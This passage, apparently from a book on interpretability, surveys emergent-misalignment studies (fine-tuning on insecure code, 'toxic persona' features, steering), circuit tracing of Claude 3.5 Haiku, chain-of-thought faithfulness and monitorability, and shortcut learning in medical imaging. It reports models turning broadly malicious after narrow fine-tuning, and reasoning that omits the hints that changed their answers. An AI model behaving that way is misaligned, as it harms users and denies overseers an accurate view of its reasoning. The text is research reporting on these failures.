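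*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the requests presented it as teaching material. This suggests that the model responded to what the insecure code implied about its author, and not just to the code. But the contrast did not appear when Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, repeated the comparison on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B. That model gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after training on insecure code, and 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the educational version.

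The effect also varies across models. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but among 12 open models they found it consistently in only two, both with more than 200 billion weights. On average, the affected models had learned 93% of the coding task before any misalignment appeared, so developers could often avoid it by stopping training early. Other training data have a stronger effect on small models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models with 7 to 27 billion weights on subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice, and all four became misaligned, at rates between 17% and 35%.

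In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to find out what had changed inside GPT-4o. This is a second network that rewrites a layer's state as a combination of many features, only a few of them active at a time, and is meant to undo superposition. Theirs had 2.1 million features. They compared the model before and after fine-tuning and picked out 1,000 features whose activity had risen. They then added each feature's direction to the layer's state while the original model answered questions, a kind of intervention known as steering.

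One feature that stood out is most active, in ordinary text, on the speech of morally questionable characters, so Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original model produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed them. They suggest that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. Strengthening the features of a bad character makes flawed code more likely and so lowers the loss during fine-tuning. The same features also affect what the model writes about other subjects, so its answers on those subjects change too.

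The feature also gave an early warning. When only 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, its activity had already risen substantially, but the model gave no misaligned answers in the tests. Misaligned answers appeared when the share of bad examples was larger.

This causal explanation is only partial. Steering with different features leads to different kinds of bad behaviour, such as illegal recommendations or false statements, and no single feature reproduces the mixture found in any of the fine-tuned models. Wang and colleagues say they have a limited understanding of how features relate to behaviour. Their case was also unusually easy, because they already knew what misbehaviour to look for and could produce it at will.

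Any strong disturbance might make a model behave badly, so these experiments need a control, which Vetter and colleagues provided. They steered Gemma 2, Llama and Qwen models with features whose descriptions suggested a connection with misalignment, and with 50 random features whose activity had shifted during fine-tuning. At each feature's best setting, those selected by description produced misaligned answers 2% to 5% of the time on average, and the random ones at most 0.2%. A single feature in a larger Gemma model raised the rate to 62%, well above any rate produced by fine-tuning. Yet only a fifth of the features selected by description induced misalignment at all, and a feature that strongly induced it in one model did not necessarily remove it from a fine-tuned one.

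Nadaf tested whether the structure exists before fine-tuning. He gave a model that had not been fine-tuned the same text twice, attributed once to a reckless speaker and once to a careful one, and derived a small set of directions from the differences in its internal state. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning on bad advice cut the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions had no effect. Adding the derived directions to the original model raised its share of misaligned answers to as much as 45.4%. These results come from one researcher and one model. With the directions removed, the model also did not learn to give the bad advice, so the experiment shows that bad behaviour in general depends on these directions, but not why training on a narrow kind of bad advice leads to broader misalignment.

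Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the idea of a persona. They measured the distance between the original model's internal state for a new question and its average state for the fine-tuning examples. The closer the question, the more harmful the answer after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data. They could calculate these distances before fine-tuning. Changing only the form of the examples, from advice to code or from code to advice, roughly halved the effect.

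An intervention also provided evidence against a single direction for misalignment. A model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction lowered this to 1.3%, but removing the direction found in a model trained on insecure code raised it to 15.3%.

Li and colleagues' argument against personas is weaker. When they instructed models to be evil, harmfulness did not, on average, depend on distance in the same way as after fine-tuning. But the models differed widely. In Olmo, one of the four, the correlation was almost the same under the instruction (−0.66) as after fine-tuning (−0.65). The main correlation also looks tidier than the results for single questions, because they averaged the scores of up to 20 questions at similar distances.

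The two accounts may be less opposed than their titles suggest. Distance predicts which questions will get harmful answers, while the persona features concern what causes those answers. But Li and colleagues' result does rule out a single direction as the cause in every model, whatever its training data.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Researchers studying emergent misalignment change the model themselves, so they can compare it before and after. They have no such comparison for an ordinary answer, so they have to follow the calculation from the question to the answer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic developed a method for this in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). They replace some parts of a language model with components that are easier to interpret and trained to imitate the originals. They then trace how features in this replacement model affect one another on a particular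 prompt, and draw the result as a graph.

Anthropic researchers applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, released in October 2024. In one prompt, they asked for the sum of 36 and 59. The graph showed two parallel routes. One estimates roughly how large the sum is. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. If the estimate places the sum between 88 and 97, for example, then 95 is the only number that fits both.

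When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add the tens. Nothing in the graph corresponded to carrying a 1. The model had learned to add by predicting text that contains sums, and to describe addition from text in which people describe it. Its training didn't require the description to match the calculation.

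A graph of this kind is at first only a hypothesis, because it describes the replacement and not the original model. The researchers test it by changing features in the original. If the account of 36 + 59 is right, replacing the features for "6 and 9" with those for "6 and 8" should make the model answer 94, since the estimate of the size would stay the same and only the last digit would change. If the model carried a 1 instead, there would be no reason to expect separate routes that one could alter independently.

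The researchers found that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then the graphs captured only part of what the model was doing. A graph for one sum also doesn't show how the model adds in general, whereas the circle method covers all 12,769 pairs.

### Whether written reasoning mentions what changed the answer

Many recent language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Unlike an explanation requested afterwards of how the model added two numbers, these written steps become part of the input for each later token and can influence the answer. However, they do not necessarily record how the model reached it.

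Experimenters can plant a hint to test whether a model's written reasoning shows how it reached its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at one of the answers, such as a remark that a professor favoured it. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably caused the switch, and a faithful account of the reasoning would mention it. In such cases Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, 39%. The rest of the time, the written reasoning supported the new answer on other grounds.

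Hints are an artificial test, but the problem also occurs without them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) used ordinary questions and looked for contradictions. For example, one can ask whether river A is longer than river B, and then whether B is longer than A. A model that answers "yes" both times, with a plausible argument each time, cannot have reached both answers by comparing the lengths correctly. Models trained to reason at length did better, but were still not entirely faithful.

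Another test changes the written reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers cut the text short, put mistakes into it or paraphrased it. Suppose a model writes that 12 + 9 = 21 on its way to a total, and an experimenter changes the 21 to 31. If the total also goes up by 10, the model used that line to calculate it. If the total stays the same, either the model did not use the line or it corrected the error later. Such experiments suggest that the faithfulness of a model's written reasoning varies with the task and with how the reasoning is structured.

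Recent results are mixed. *Lie to Me* reports a comparison in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training, though it used only one kind of hint, a suggestion that someone favours a particular answer. Another comparison found that a model's internal draft may be more faithful than the text it shows the user. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) also examines this gap. In September 2026, OpenAI reported decreased monitorability in its model GPT-6 Astra.

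Monitorability is the extent to which an observer can use a model's written reasoning to notice what the model is doing. It differs from faithfulness. A model that writes nothing false can still be hard to monitor if it leaves out the factor that mattered, while a text that omits some influences may still give an observer much of what they need. Sydney Von Arx and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argued in 2025 that written reasoning may be highly informative even if it is "unfaithful". The hint experiments are consistent with this, because a model can follow a hint by copying an answer, which requires no written steps. When a task is too long to finish without writing anything down, more of the model's reasoning should appear in the text.

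Still, a hint that changes the answer is the sort of reason someone asking "why?" wants to hear. A patient would want to know if a system had changed its diagnosis because the referral letter mentioned a suspicion.

### Explanations made after the calculation

The model's account of carrying the 1 is a post-hoc explanation, made after the calculation and separately from it. Most explanations people see of image networks are also post-hoc. A common example is a heatmap, which colours the parts of a scan that supposedly mattered most.

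Heatmaps are easy to believe when they highlight what a person would have looked at. For the patient with cancer whose Sybil score came almost entirely from outside the nodules, a heatmap centred on the nodules would have reassured a radiologist but been wrong. Anyone with access to the system can test a heatmap by blanking out the bright regions and, separately, equally large dark ones. If the heatmap is right, blanking out the bright regions will change the score more.

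Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed a simpler test in 2018. They replaced the trained weights of an image network with random numbers, so that it could no longer recognise anything, and made the heatmaps again. Some methods produced nearly the same heatmaps as before, so those heatmaps could not have been explaining what the network had learned. They followed the outlines of objects in the image.

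A post-hoc explanation can also be correct for one case and misleading for another. In the invented tumour network, "age raises the score" is true of the patient with the 20 mm tumour but false of a patient of the same age with a 40 mm tumour. The explanation doesn't show which cases it covers, so someone has to state the range in which it holds.

### Several explanations that pass the same tests

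Interventions can rule out bad explanations, but more than one may remain. Finding even one circuit that performs the task can be computationally hard in a large network, but researchers can test every circuit in a tiny one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks with two hidden layers of three neurons on the same "exactly one" task as the drug networks.

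In one of these networks, 85 circuits could each perform the task perfectly on their own. Méloux and colleagues then looked for ways to read the neurons of each circuit as logical steps, such as "at least one is on" or "both are on". They found an average of 536 consistent readings per circuit, more than 45,000 in total.

Researchers also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and searching for places in the network where it might be running. They test each place with an interchange, which means taking an internal value computed for one input, inserting it into the calculation for another, and checking whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

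In the original drug network, for example, the candidate algorithm is "at least one drug, but not both", with h₁ standing for "at least one" and h₂ for "both". For a patient on the first drug only, h₁ is 1 and h₂ is 0. Replacing that h₂ with the h₂ of a patient on both drugs changes it to 1. Under the algorithm, the answer should now be no, because "both" is true. The network outputs 1 − 2 = −1, which counts as no if outputs below one half mean no. The network also matches the algorithm on all the other interchanges, so the algorithm passes.

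Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms on their network, and both fitted perfectly, in 159 different places between them. The median number of explanations that started from circuits rose from 38 in networks with two neurons per hidden layer to about 910,000 in networks with five, and no network had exactly one explanation. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to about four tasks.

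Preferring the simplest explanation does not solve the problem, because several may be equally simple. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to dismiss a completely different account. They accept that large language models may differ from their toy networks, but think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales has to show that it does.

This also bears on the circle method, though less than one might expect from the 85 circuits. Each of those circuits only had to be sufficient. Nanda and colleagues showed that their ten directions were also necessary, because the network did worse than guessing without them, and that it could do without nearly everything else. Any other explanation of that network would have to involve the same ten directions, but the researchers did not search systematically for other algorithms that use them.

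Another reply is that an explanation need not be unique if it is useful. Méloux and colleagues give a dispute as an example. Makelov and colleagues warned that an intervention may activate a dormant pathway, a part of the network that can change the output but normally plays no role. The experiment then succeeds even though the resulting explanation of how the network works is wrong. Wu and colleagues answered, among other things, that such an explanation still lets people predict and control the network.

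That is a good reply if the aim is to control the model. An engineer who wants to stop a model from giving harmful answers can subtract the toxic persona feature without knowing whether another explanation fits equally well. The reply is not enough for someone who wants to know why the model gave a particular answer, because a dormant pathway played no part in producing that answer.

For that purpose, an explanation should predict how the output will change when someone alters a particular part by a particular amount, and which parts can be removed without any effect. These predictions should hold for interventions that weren't used to find the explanation, including the removal of parts that were active when the network gave the answer. Changes of the same size to randomly chosen parts should not produce the same effect. When two explanations meet all these conditions, researchers have to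 find an intervention for which they predict different results. For the two drug networks, setting h₂ to zero was enough to distinguish them.

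## Whether an unexplained pattern belongs to the world or to the data

Intervening on a network can show what it relies on, but not why that feature correlates with the right answer. Suppose further experiments confirmed that Sybil infers a patient's age from the brightness of the spine. They still wouldn't show whether brightness predicts cancer because older people get more cancer or because the hospital happened to scan its cancer patients on a machine that shows bone differently.

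### Where a correlation can come from

A correlation in a data set may reflect the phenomenon being studied, how the sample was collected, the measuring device, or chance. Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2024) give examples of several of these in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*. They trained networks on medical images, then used an image generator to redraw the images with one property exaggerated or reduced. A panel of doctors, engineers and social scientists looked at the properties that changed a network's score most and suggested where each correlation came from.

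In photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, wider veins made a network more likely to classify the person as a smoker. Earlier research had linked smoking to wider retinal vessels, so this correlation probably exists in the world and not only in the data.

The panel attributed another correlation to how the sample was selected. In photographs of the front of the eye, a thicker pale ring around the cornea made a network less likely to predict poorly controlled blood sugar. This was surprising, because the ring is more common in older people, whose blood sugar tends to be higher. But the photographs came from a screening programme that refers its sickest patients elsewhere, so the older patients who remain tend to be healthier.

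Imaging devices and the way they are used also leave traces in the data. Hospitals often X-ray very ill patients in bed with a portable machine, whose images vary more in exposure. The panel thought this might explain why exposure affected a network's judgment that an X-ray was abnormal. *Interpretable Fundus Image Classification via Ring-Based Retinal Vasculature Features* (2026) reports that image networks performed differently when researchers standardised how much of the retina a photograph showed and where the retina lay in the frame.

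A correlation can be true of a population and still mislead. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* (Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues, 2026) scored 1,653 retinal photographs from the Japanese island of Kumejima on a scale from 0 (typically male) to 1 (typically female). Smokers had more masculine scores on average (0.39, against 0.57 for non-smokers) because 69.5% of the men smoked and only 15.1% of the women. Among men, smokers averaged 0.34 and non-smokers 0.36, and among women 0.65 and 0.64, with no significant difference in either group. The correlation reflects who smoked on Kumejima, and would disappear on an island where men and women smoked equally often.

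### What a test on held-out data rules out

If researchers test 10,000 variables that have nothing to do with a disease, and accept any correlation that would arise by chance only once in a thousand tries, they should expect to find about ten false correlations. They can expose these by testing the ten variables again on new patients. At the same threshold, there is about a one in a hundred chance that any of the ten will pass again.

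A test on held-out data protects against coincidences in the same way. There is no reason to expect a coincidence in the training examples to recur in other patients, so a network that had learned only coincidences would do no better than guessing. This protection weakens if developers use the same test repeatedly. If they try 1,000 useless systems on the same 100 patients, half of whom are ill, the best of them will probably get about 66 right by luck.

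Even a clean test cannot rule out the other explanations when the held-out patients come from the same source as the training patients. Suppose a cancer centre contributes 1,000 scans, 900 of them from patients with cancer, and a general hospital contributes 1,000, 100 of them from patients with cancer. The two scanners leave slightly different noise in the image. A network that recognises only the noise, and answers "cancer" for every scan from the cancer centre and "no cancer" for every scan from the general hospital, gets 900 right at each place and is 90% accurate. It will be about 90% accurate on held-out scans too, and testing it on a million more from the same two places would only make that figure more precise. At a third hospital that owns both scanners and sends each patient to whichever is free, the network's answer would be unrelated to whether the patient has cancer.

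A pattern like this is a shortcut, meaning it predicts well in the data collected but is not connected with what the system is meant to detect. This one depends on the scanners having different noise and also receiving different mixes of patients. If each scanner had received the same mix, the noise would still distinguish the scanners but would not predict cancer.

Some shortcuts are harder to tell from medical knowledge. *Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models* describes networks that diagnose artery disease from scans that use light and sound. A patient's sex affects the scan, for instance through the thickness of skin and fat, and may also affect the risk of the disease. If most of the ill patients in a data set happen to be men, a network may rely on sex much more than the real difference in risk justifies.

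### Correlations that any large table must contain

In *The Deluge of Spurious Correlations in Big Data* (2017), the mathematicians Cristian Calude and Giuseppe Longo proved that a large enough data set must contain regularities of any given size, whatever the data are about.

If each of nine consecutive days is either rainy or dry, at least three evenly spaced days must have the same weather. Eight days can avoid this, for example with two rainy days, two dry, two rainy and two dry. But if the ninth day is rainy, days 1, 5 and 9 match, and if it is dry, days 7, 8 and 9 do. The general theorem, which van der Waerden proved in 1927, covers any number of kinds of weather and any number of evenly spaced matching days, given a long enough record. Calude and Longo used this and related theorems to show that the size of a dataset alone guarantees such regularities. They call a correlation spurious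 if it would also appear in a large enough table of randomly generated data, and they conclude that most correlations are spurious in this sense.

This is a good argument against assuming that a pattern must mean something because the data set is huge. But the theorem guarantees only that some three days will match, not which three, and the match doesn't help forecast the tenth day. A system that had learned such a regularity would fail on held-out data. The number of days required also grows very fast. Guaranteeing six evenly spaced days alike takes 1,132 days, and nobody knows the exact number for seven.

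"Most" also depends on counting every possible table equally, and hospital records are not a random draw from all possible tables. For a correlation specified beforehand, more data make chance a worse explanation, and the proof does not contradict this. A fair coin comes up heads at least 60% of the time in 38% of runs of 10 tosses, in about 3% of runs of 100, and almost never in runs of 1,000. The danger Calude and Longo describe comes from searching a large table for any pattern it holds, and the remedy is to test the pattern on a fresh sample.

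### COVID-19 detectors

Early in the pandemic, many groups reported networks that could detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays almost perfectly. The groups often took their positive images from new collections of COVID-19 cases and their negative images from an older archive at other hospitals, as in the example with two scanners.

Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee rebuilt such detectors in 2021. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the ranking measure Du and colleagues reported for the nodule scores, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The AUC was above 0.99 on held-out images from the same sources but fell below 0.8 on images from other hospitals.

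To find the cause of the drop, DeGrave and colleagues made heatmaps and used a generator to turn negative images into ones the networks would classify as positive. Besides the lungs, the networks were responding to the letters that technicians place on an X-ray to mark left and right, the edges of the image and the position of the shoulders. All three differed between the collections. The letters depend on a hospital's habits, and the position of the shoulders depends partly on whether the patient was standing or lying in bed.

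An AUC between 0.7 and 0.8 is better than guessing, so some of the signal may still have been medical. But that signal could also have come from shortcuts that the hospitals had in common. If very ill patients lie down for their X-rays everywhere, posture will help predict COVID-19 at a new hospital too.

### Race in X-rays

In 2022, Judy Gichoya and colleagues reported that networks could predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, which radiologists cannot do. For chest X-rays, the AUC was between 0.91 and 0.99, including on images from hospitals that had supplied no training data. A shortcut peculiar to one hospital would not have worked on images from the others.

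The researchers then tested whether other factors could explain the result. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and patients' diseases predicted it with an AUC of 0.61. Networks still predicted race well from single parts of the image, and from images with so much detail filtered out that a person could no longer tell they were X-rays.

These tests rule out several simple explanations, but each covers only one factor, and a network can combine many weak cues. Hospitals in the same country may also share customs about who gets which kind of X-ray. In 2024, William Lotter examined how technicians take and process the images. He found that the predicted race shifted with the width of the view, the contrast settings and whether the hospital had used a portable machine. Reducing the influence of such settings on diagnostic networks also narrowed a racial gap in missed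 diagnoses. Some of the signal therefore probably comes from the machines and how people use them, though Lotter did not account for all of it.

Lang and colleagues trained their own race classifier, with an AUC of 0.961, and found three properties that affected its predictions. One was how much the bones stood out: making them more prominent raised the predicted probability that a patient was Black. Some studies report differences in average bone density between racial groups, but the panel would not call the difference biological, because nutrition, environment or something about the data could also produce it. Another was the size of the upper lung, with a larger one lowering the probability. A larger upper lung can be a sign of chronic lung disease. Some studies find this disease less often in Black patients, and others find that doctors screen Black patients for it less.

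The remaining property was the height of the collarbones, which are higher in X-rays taken in bed. Black patients in the United States go to hospital more often, so the panel expected high collarbones to raise the predicted probability that a patient was Black. They lowered it instead. The panel then suggested that this training set might have contained relatively more white patients among the images taken in bed. That may well be true, but it needs to be tested separately because this kind of explanation could fit either result.

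The race that people report is a social category, and its correlations with bones, lungs and machines can each have a different history, so none of these findings could reveal race itself in the body. Whether the pattern belongs to the world has no single answer here, because unequal access to hospitals is as much a part of the world as bone density.

### Sex in the retina

Eye doctors had looked at retinal photographs for over a century without being able to tell men's from women's. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) trained networks on photographs from 284,335 patients to predict age, blood pressure and other risk factors for heart disease. Almost as a by-product, the networks also predicted sex, with an AUC of 0.97.

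They got that figure both for 12,026 people from UK Biobank, a large British research project, and for 999 patients of EyePACS, an American screening service for diabetic eye disease. Most of the British were white and did not have diabetes, while most of the Americans were Hispanic and had diabetes. The British photographs came from one type of camera and the American ones from several, so a quirk of one camera is an unlikely explanation. But the networks had trained on other patients from both sources, so they could have learned a separate shortcut for each.

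Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) ran a harder test in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*. They trained a network on 84,743 photographs from UK Biobank and tried it on 252 from an eye hospital. According to *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology*, accuracy fell from 86.5% to 78.6%. Most, but not all, of the pattern therefore carried over to the hospital's photographs.

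It is harder to tell which features the networks use. Poplin and colleagues' heatmaps mainly highlighted the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. But the heatmaps came from separate, smaller networks trained for that purpose, so they are only indirect evidence about the network that scored 0.97. A heatmap also doesn't show what is different about the area it marks.

Dieck, Ibarra et al. (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, collected their colleagues' guesses about what distinguishes women's retinas from men's, which ranged from the thickness of the nerve to traces of mascara. They trained a network that identified sex correctly 82.9% of the time and used it to test one of the guesses. In most women, each cell uses only one of its two X chromosomes, and which one varies from cell to cell, so the retina is a patchwork. If the network recognised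 women by this patchwork, it should not recognise women with Turner syndrome, who have a single X chromosome. It classified 33 of 36 such patients as female, so they rejected the idea.

Next, the researchers covered parts of each photograph with grey squares and measured how the network's score changed. Covering the area around the optic disc affected the score most. After examining that area in hundreds of photographs, they noticed that the angles between certain blood vessels differed between the sexes. They taught this sign to 210 people in an online quiz. The average score was 54%, better than chance but far below the network's.

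Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues took more care to guard against chance in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*. In 2023 they used heatmaps and synthetic images only to suggest 14 hypotheses, such as that men's retinas have more branching vessels. They tested all 14 on 100 photographs not used in training, and nine passed. They then tested those nine on 400 other photographs, and five passed again: men had a greater total length of vessels, more branches, more branching points, vessels covering more of one quarter of the retina, and a darker area around the optic disc.

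The differences also shrank. The gap in the number of branches fell from 1.07 standard deviations in the small sample to 0.27 in the larger one. This tends to happen when researchers choose the findings that look strongest in a small sample, because some of them look strong partly by luck.

Differences of this size explain little of what the best network does. The largest of the five was 0.3 standard deviations. If the values follow a bell curve, the best cut-off on that measurement alone would sort about 56% of people correctly. An AUC of 0.97 requires a gap of about 2.7 standard deviations between men's and women's scores. The five signs also came from a much weaker network, with an AUC of 0.73 at best, so nobody knows whether the stronger one uses them. Still, after a short training session on the signs, the accuracy of 26 ophthalmologists rose from 51.6% to 65.9%, and people without medical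 training improved just as much.

In 2026, hand-measured features still predicted less well than the network. Yamashita and colleagues used 42 of them, including colours, vessel angles and the shape of the optic disc, and reached 80.4% in people over 40. They compare this with an accuracy of 97% for the network, but that figure is an AUC of 0.97, and their 80.4% appears to be an AUC too. They write that the features responsible for the network's prediction remain elusive.

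Still, there is good evidence that some of the difference is in the eyes. In an earlier study by the same group, measured features predicted schoolchildren's sex with 56.3% accuracy at an average age of 8.5 years and 73.1% at 11.5. A camera artefact probably would not grow stronger around puberty, and Yamashita and colleagues suggest that sex hormones may be involved.

Other unexplained patterns seem to come from the sample. Lang and colleagues found that their network, also trained on UK Biobank, treated clearly visible vessels in the layer behind the retina as a male sign, the reverse of what earlier research had suggested. Their panel suspected that the men and women in the data differed in short-sightedness or pigmentation. Lang and colleagues also found that heavier eyeliner in photographs of the front of the eye made a network more likely to predict low haemoglobin, a common condition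 among women of reproductive age. This result makes the guess about mascara seem more plausible than Dieck and colleagues thought.

More recently, researchers have tried to remove such differences in advance. For a study of sex differences in eyes damaged by diabetes, the team behind the 14 hypotheses matched men and women for age, ethnicity, severity of the disease and blood sugar, according to Centre for Brain Health's *Specialized AI could elevate diabetes related blindness risk prevention*. In *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, the heatmaps for women concentrate on the centre of the retina and those for men on the optic disc and outer vessels. Matching deals only with recorded factors, though, and the heatmaps give a hypothesis about where to look. *Artificial intelligence in fundus photography for type 2 diabetes*,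 a review published in 2026, warns that heatmaps can change after minor alterations to an image, and that researchers in several studies never checked whether the highlighted regions matched real damage to the vessels.

### Sexual orientation in dating photographs

Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski (2018) used over 35,000 photographs from an American dating site, where users had stated whether they were looking for men or women. A network that other researchers had trained to recognise faces turned each photograph into a list of numbers, and a simple weighted score of these numbers predicted the person's orientation. Given one photograph each of a gay person and a straight person, the system correctly identified which was gay 81% of the time for men and 71% for women. Human judges were right 61% and 54% of the time. With five photographs of each person, the system reached 91% and 83%.

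Wang and Kosinski took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence both sexual orientation and the shape of the face. But their system could succeed even if the theory were false. Sullivan (2022) points out in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that, as Wang and Kosinski acknowledged, many of the features the system tracked were cultural, such as grooming and the conventions of profile pictures.

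Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Alexander Todorov and Margaret Mitchell tested how well such things could predict orientation without photographs. They asked 8,000 Americans about their orientation and appearance. Their crude rule for a pair of women, one of them a lesbian, was to guess that the woman wearing eyeshadow was straight if only one wore it, and to toss a coin if both or neither did. This was right 63% of the time. Adding six more yes-or-no questions, about things like hair length, glasses and working outdoors, raised this to 70%, almost the same as the system's 71% with one photograph.

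They also thought that some apparent differences in facial shape came from the camera angle. A photograph taken from slightly below makes the chin look larger and the forehead smaller, and straight men seemed to take more of their pictures that way.

John Leuner's 2019 replication supports only part of this. With 20,910 new dating photographs, his network was right 68% of the time for men and 77% for women. Its predictions stayed much the same when a person changed glasses, make-up, facial hair or the angle of the head, and he found no correlation between head angle and sexual orientation in his data. But a system given only heavily blurred faces still reached 63% and 72%, so broad areas of colour and brightness carried much of the information. Leuner did not determine how much came from the shape of the face and how much from grooming and lifestyle.

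The pattern appeared in two data sets, so chance is no longer a plausible explanation. But both sets consist of pictures that people chose to attract a partner, and a gay man choosing a picture for other men may follow different conventions from a straight man choosing one for women. Nobody has shown that the pattern would also appear in photographs taken under uniform conditions and not selected by the subjects or their friends. In *Enchanted Determinism*, Campolo and Crawford (2020) include this study among their examples of magical language about AI.

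### Patterns that people cannot see

Many of these patterns turn out to be shortcuts, but Andrew Ilyas and colleagues showed in 2019 that we shouldn't dismiss a pattern just because people cannot perceive it. Their experiment uses adversarial changes that fool a network but are too slight for a person to see.

They started with small photographs of ten kinds of object, such as cats, dogs and ships. They gave each photograph a random label and altered it slightly until an ordinary network assigned it that label. A picture of a dog might be labelled "cat" and contain faint changes that made the network classify it as a cat. To a person, the results look like ordinary photographs with meaningless labels.

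Ilyas and colleagues then trained a new network on this collection alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with the right labels. It got 63% right, when it should have got only about 10%, the same as guessing, if the faint changes were just a quirk of the first network. In a stricter version, they always moved the label to the next category on the list, so that learning from the visible object would lead to wrong answers in the test. A network trained on this version still got 44% right.

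The faint patterns must therefore also occur in ordinary photographs of cats, and be associated with cats often enough to be useful. Preetum Nakkiran replied that not every adversarial change relies on such patterns. He constructed changes that fool one network but don't help another learn anything about ordinary images.

The experiment also doesn't show that the patterns are features of cats themselves. The test photographs came from the same collection as the originals, so the patterns could reflect how people photographed, selected or shrank the images. In 2023, Ang Li and colleagues found that patterns invisible to people were of little use to networks trained in other ways, such as by filling in missing parts of a picture, while patterns people can see remained useful. This suggests that the usefulness of the invisible patterns depends partly on the training task. But a pattern that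 predicts correctly on new images is not an accident, even if only one training method can exploit it.

### Sullivan on link uncertainty

Sullivan argues that the main obstacle to understanding the world with these systems is link uncertainty, rather than opacity. Link uncertainty is a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model with the phenomenon.

She begins with a simple model, Thomas Schelling's simulation of a neighbourhood. People of two types live on a checkerboard and move if fewer than 30% of their neighbours are of their own type. The board ends up segregated, although nobody wanted that. The model shows how mild preferences could segregate a city, but it couldn't explain segregation in any real city until researchers had evidence that people there act on such preferences. The model works the same with coins or on a computer, so a scientist can use it without knowing the details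 of the program.

Sullivan then compares three networks that she considers equally opaque. One detects melanoma from pictures of moles. Doctors already know that a mole's appearance is connected with cancer, so link uncertainty is low and the network can help them understand which moles need attention. Deep Patient predicts 78 medical conditions from hospital records. It did badly on uncomplicated diabetes, and its developers suspected this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups. That suggests the system partly tracks earlier decisions to order a test, so its link to disease is less certain. The face study has the weakest link, since most existing evidence is against the hormone theory or against a connection between face shape and orientation. Since opacity is the same in all three cases, Sullivan concludes that it can't explain the difference in understanding.

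The face study supports her argument. Even if researchers could read the system perfectly and found that it measured jaw width, they could not learn from the network whether the widths differed in the people or only in the pictures, or whether hormones were involved. The X-ray study also supports her, because Lang and colleagues' panel could see that bone mattered but could not say why it was associated with reported race. This agrees with Oh and Jin's view that claims about a mechanism need evidence from outside the model.

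The COVID-19 detectors are a more awkward case for Sullivan. Doctors knew that the disease changes the lungs in ways that X-rays show, so by the standard she applies to melanoma, link uncertainty should have been fairly low. But the networks were partly using letters and shoulders in the images, which that knowledge did not connect to the disease. Her melanoma example has the same weakness. In 2018, Akhila Narla and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the melanoma network, reported that it was more likely to call a mole malignant if the picture contained a ruler, which doctors tend to use on moles that worry them.

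Sullivan could answer that link uncertainty was high after all, since nobody had evidence for the link that the network used. That seems right, but then researchers can't judge the uncertainty without knowing something about what the network uses, which opacity hides. There is evidence that retinal vessels differ slightly between men and women, but nobody can say how far it supports a network that may be using something else.

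Sullivan allows for part of this. She accepts that a system would give little understanding if people knew only its inputs and outputs, and she relies on heatmaps to catch obvious proxies, such as snow in the background of wolf pictures. But when a heatmap highlighted the optic disc, ophthalmologists could not tell from it what to measure there. Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart made a related objection in 2022. They argue that Sullivan's claim holds for a weak kind of understanding, such as knowing that a disease can be predicted from records, but that scientists must understand the network better than they do now to explain why the disease occurs.

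Her best defence is that researchers can get evidence about the link without looking inside the network. DeGrave and colleagues learned that their detectors were unreliable by testing them at other hospitals. But the result depends on which hospitals are chosen. Testing at a hospital that also X-rays its sickest patients in bed would not reveal that a detector relies on posture, and researchers have to suspect posture before they would think to look for a hospital that X-rays every patient standing.

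## What happens when a pattern is presented without its calculation

Most people see only a result, such as a risk score, a surprising move in a game or a percentage in a headline, and never learn about the scanners, camera angles and selection of patients behind a pattern. Several critics argue that such a result can gain authority because nobody can show where it came from. This is partly a claim about how people behave, which experiments can test.

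### Accuracy and mystery

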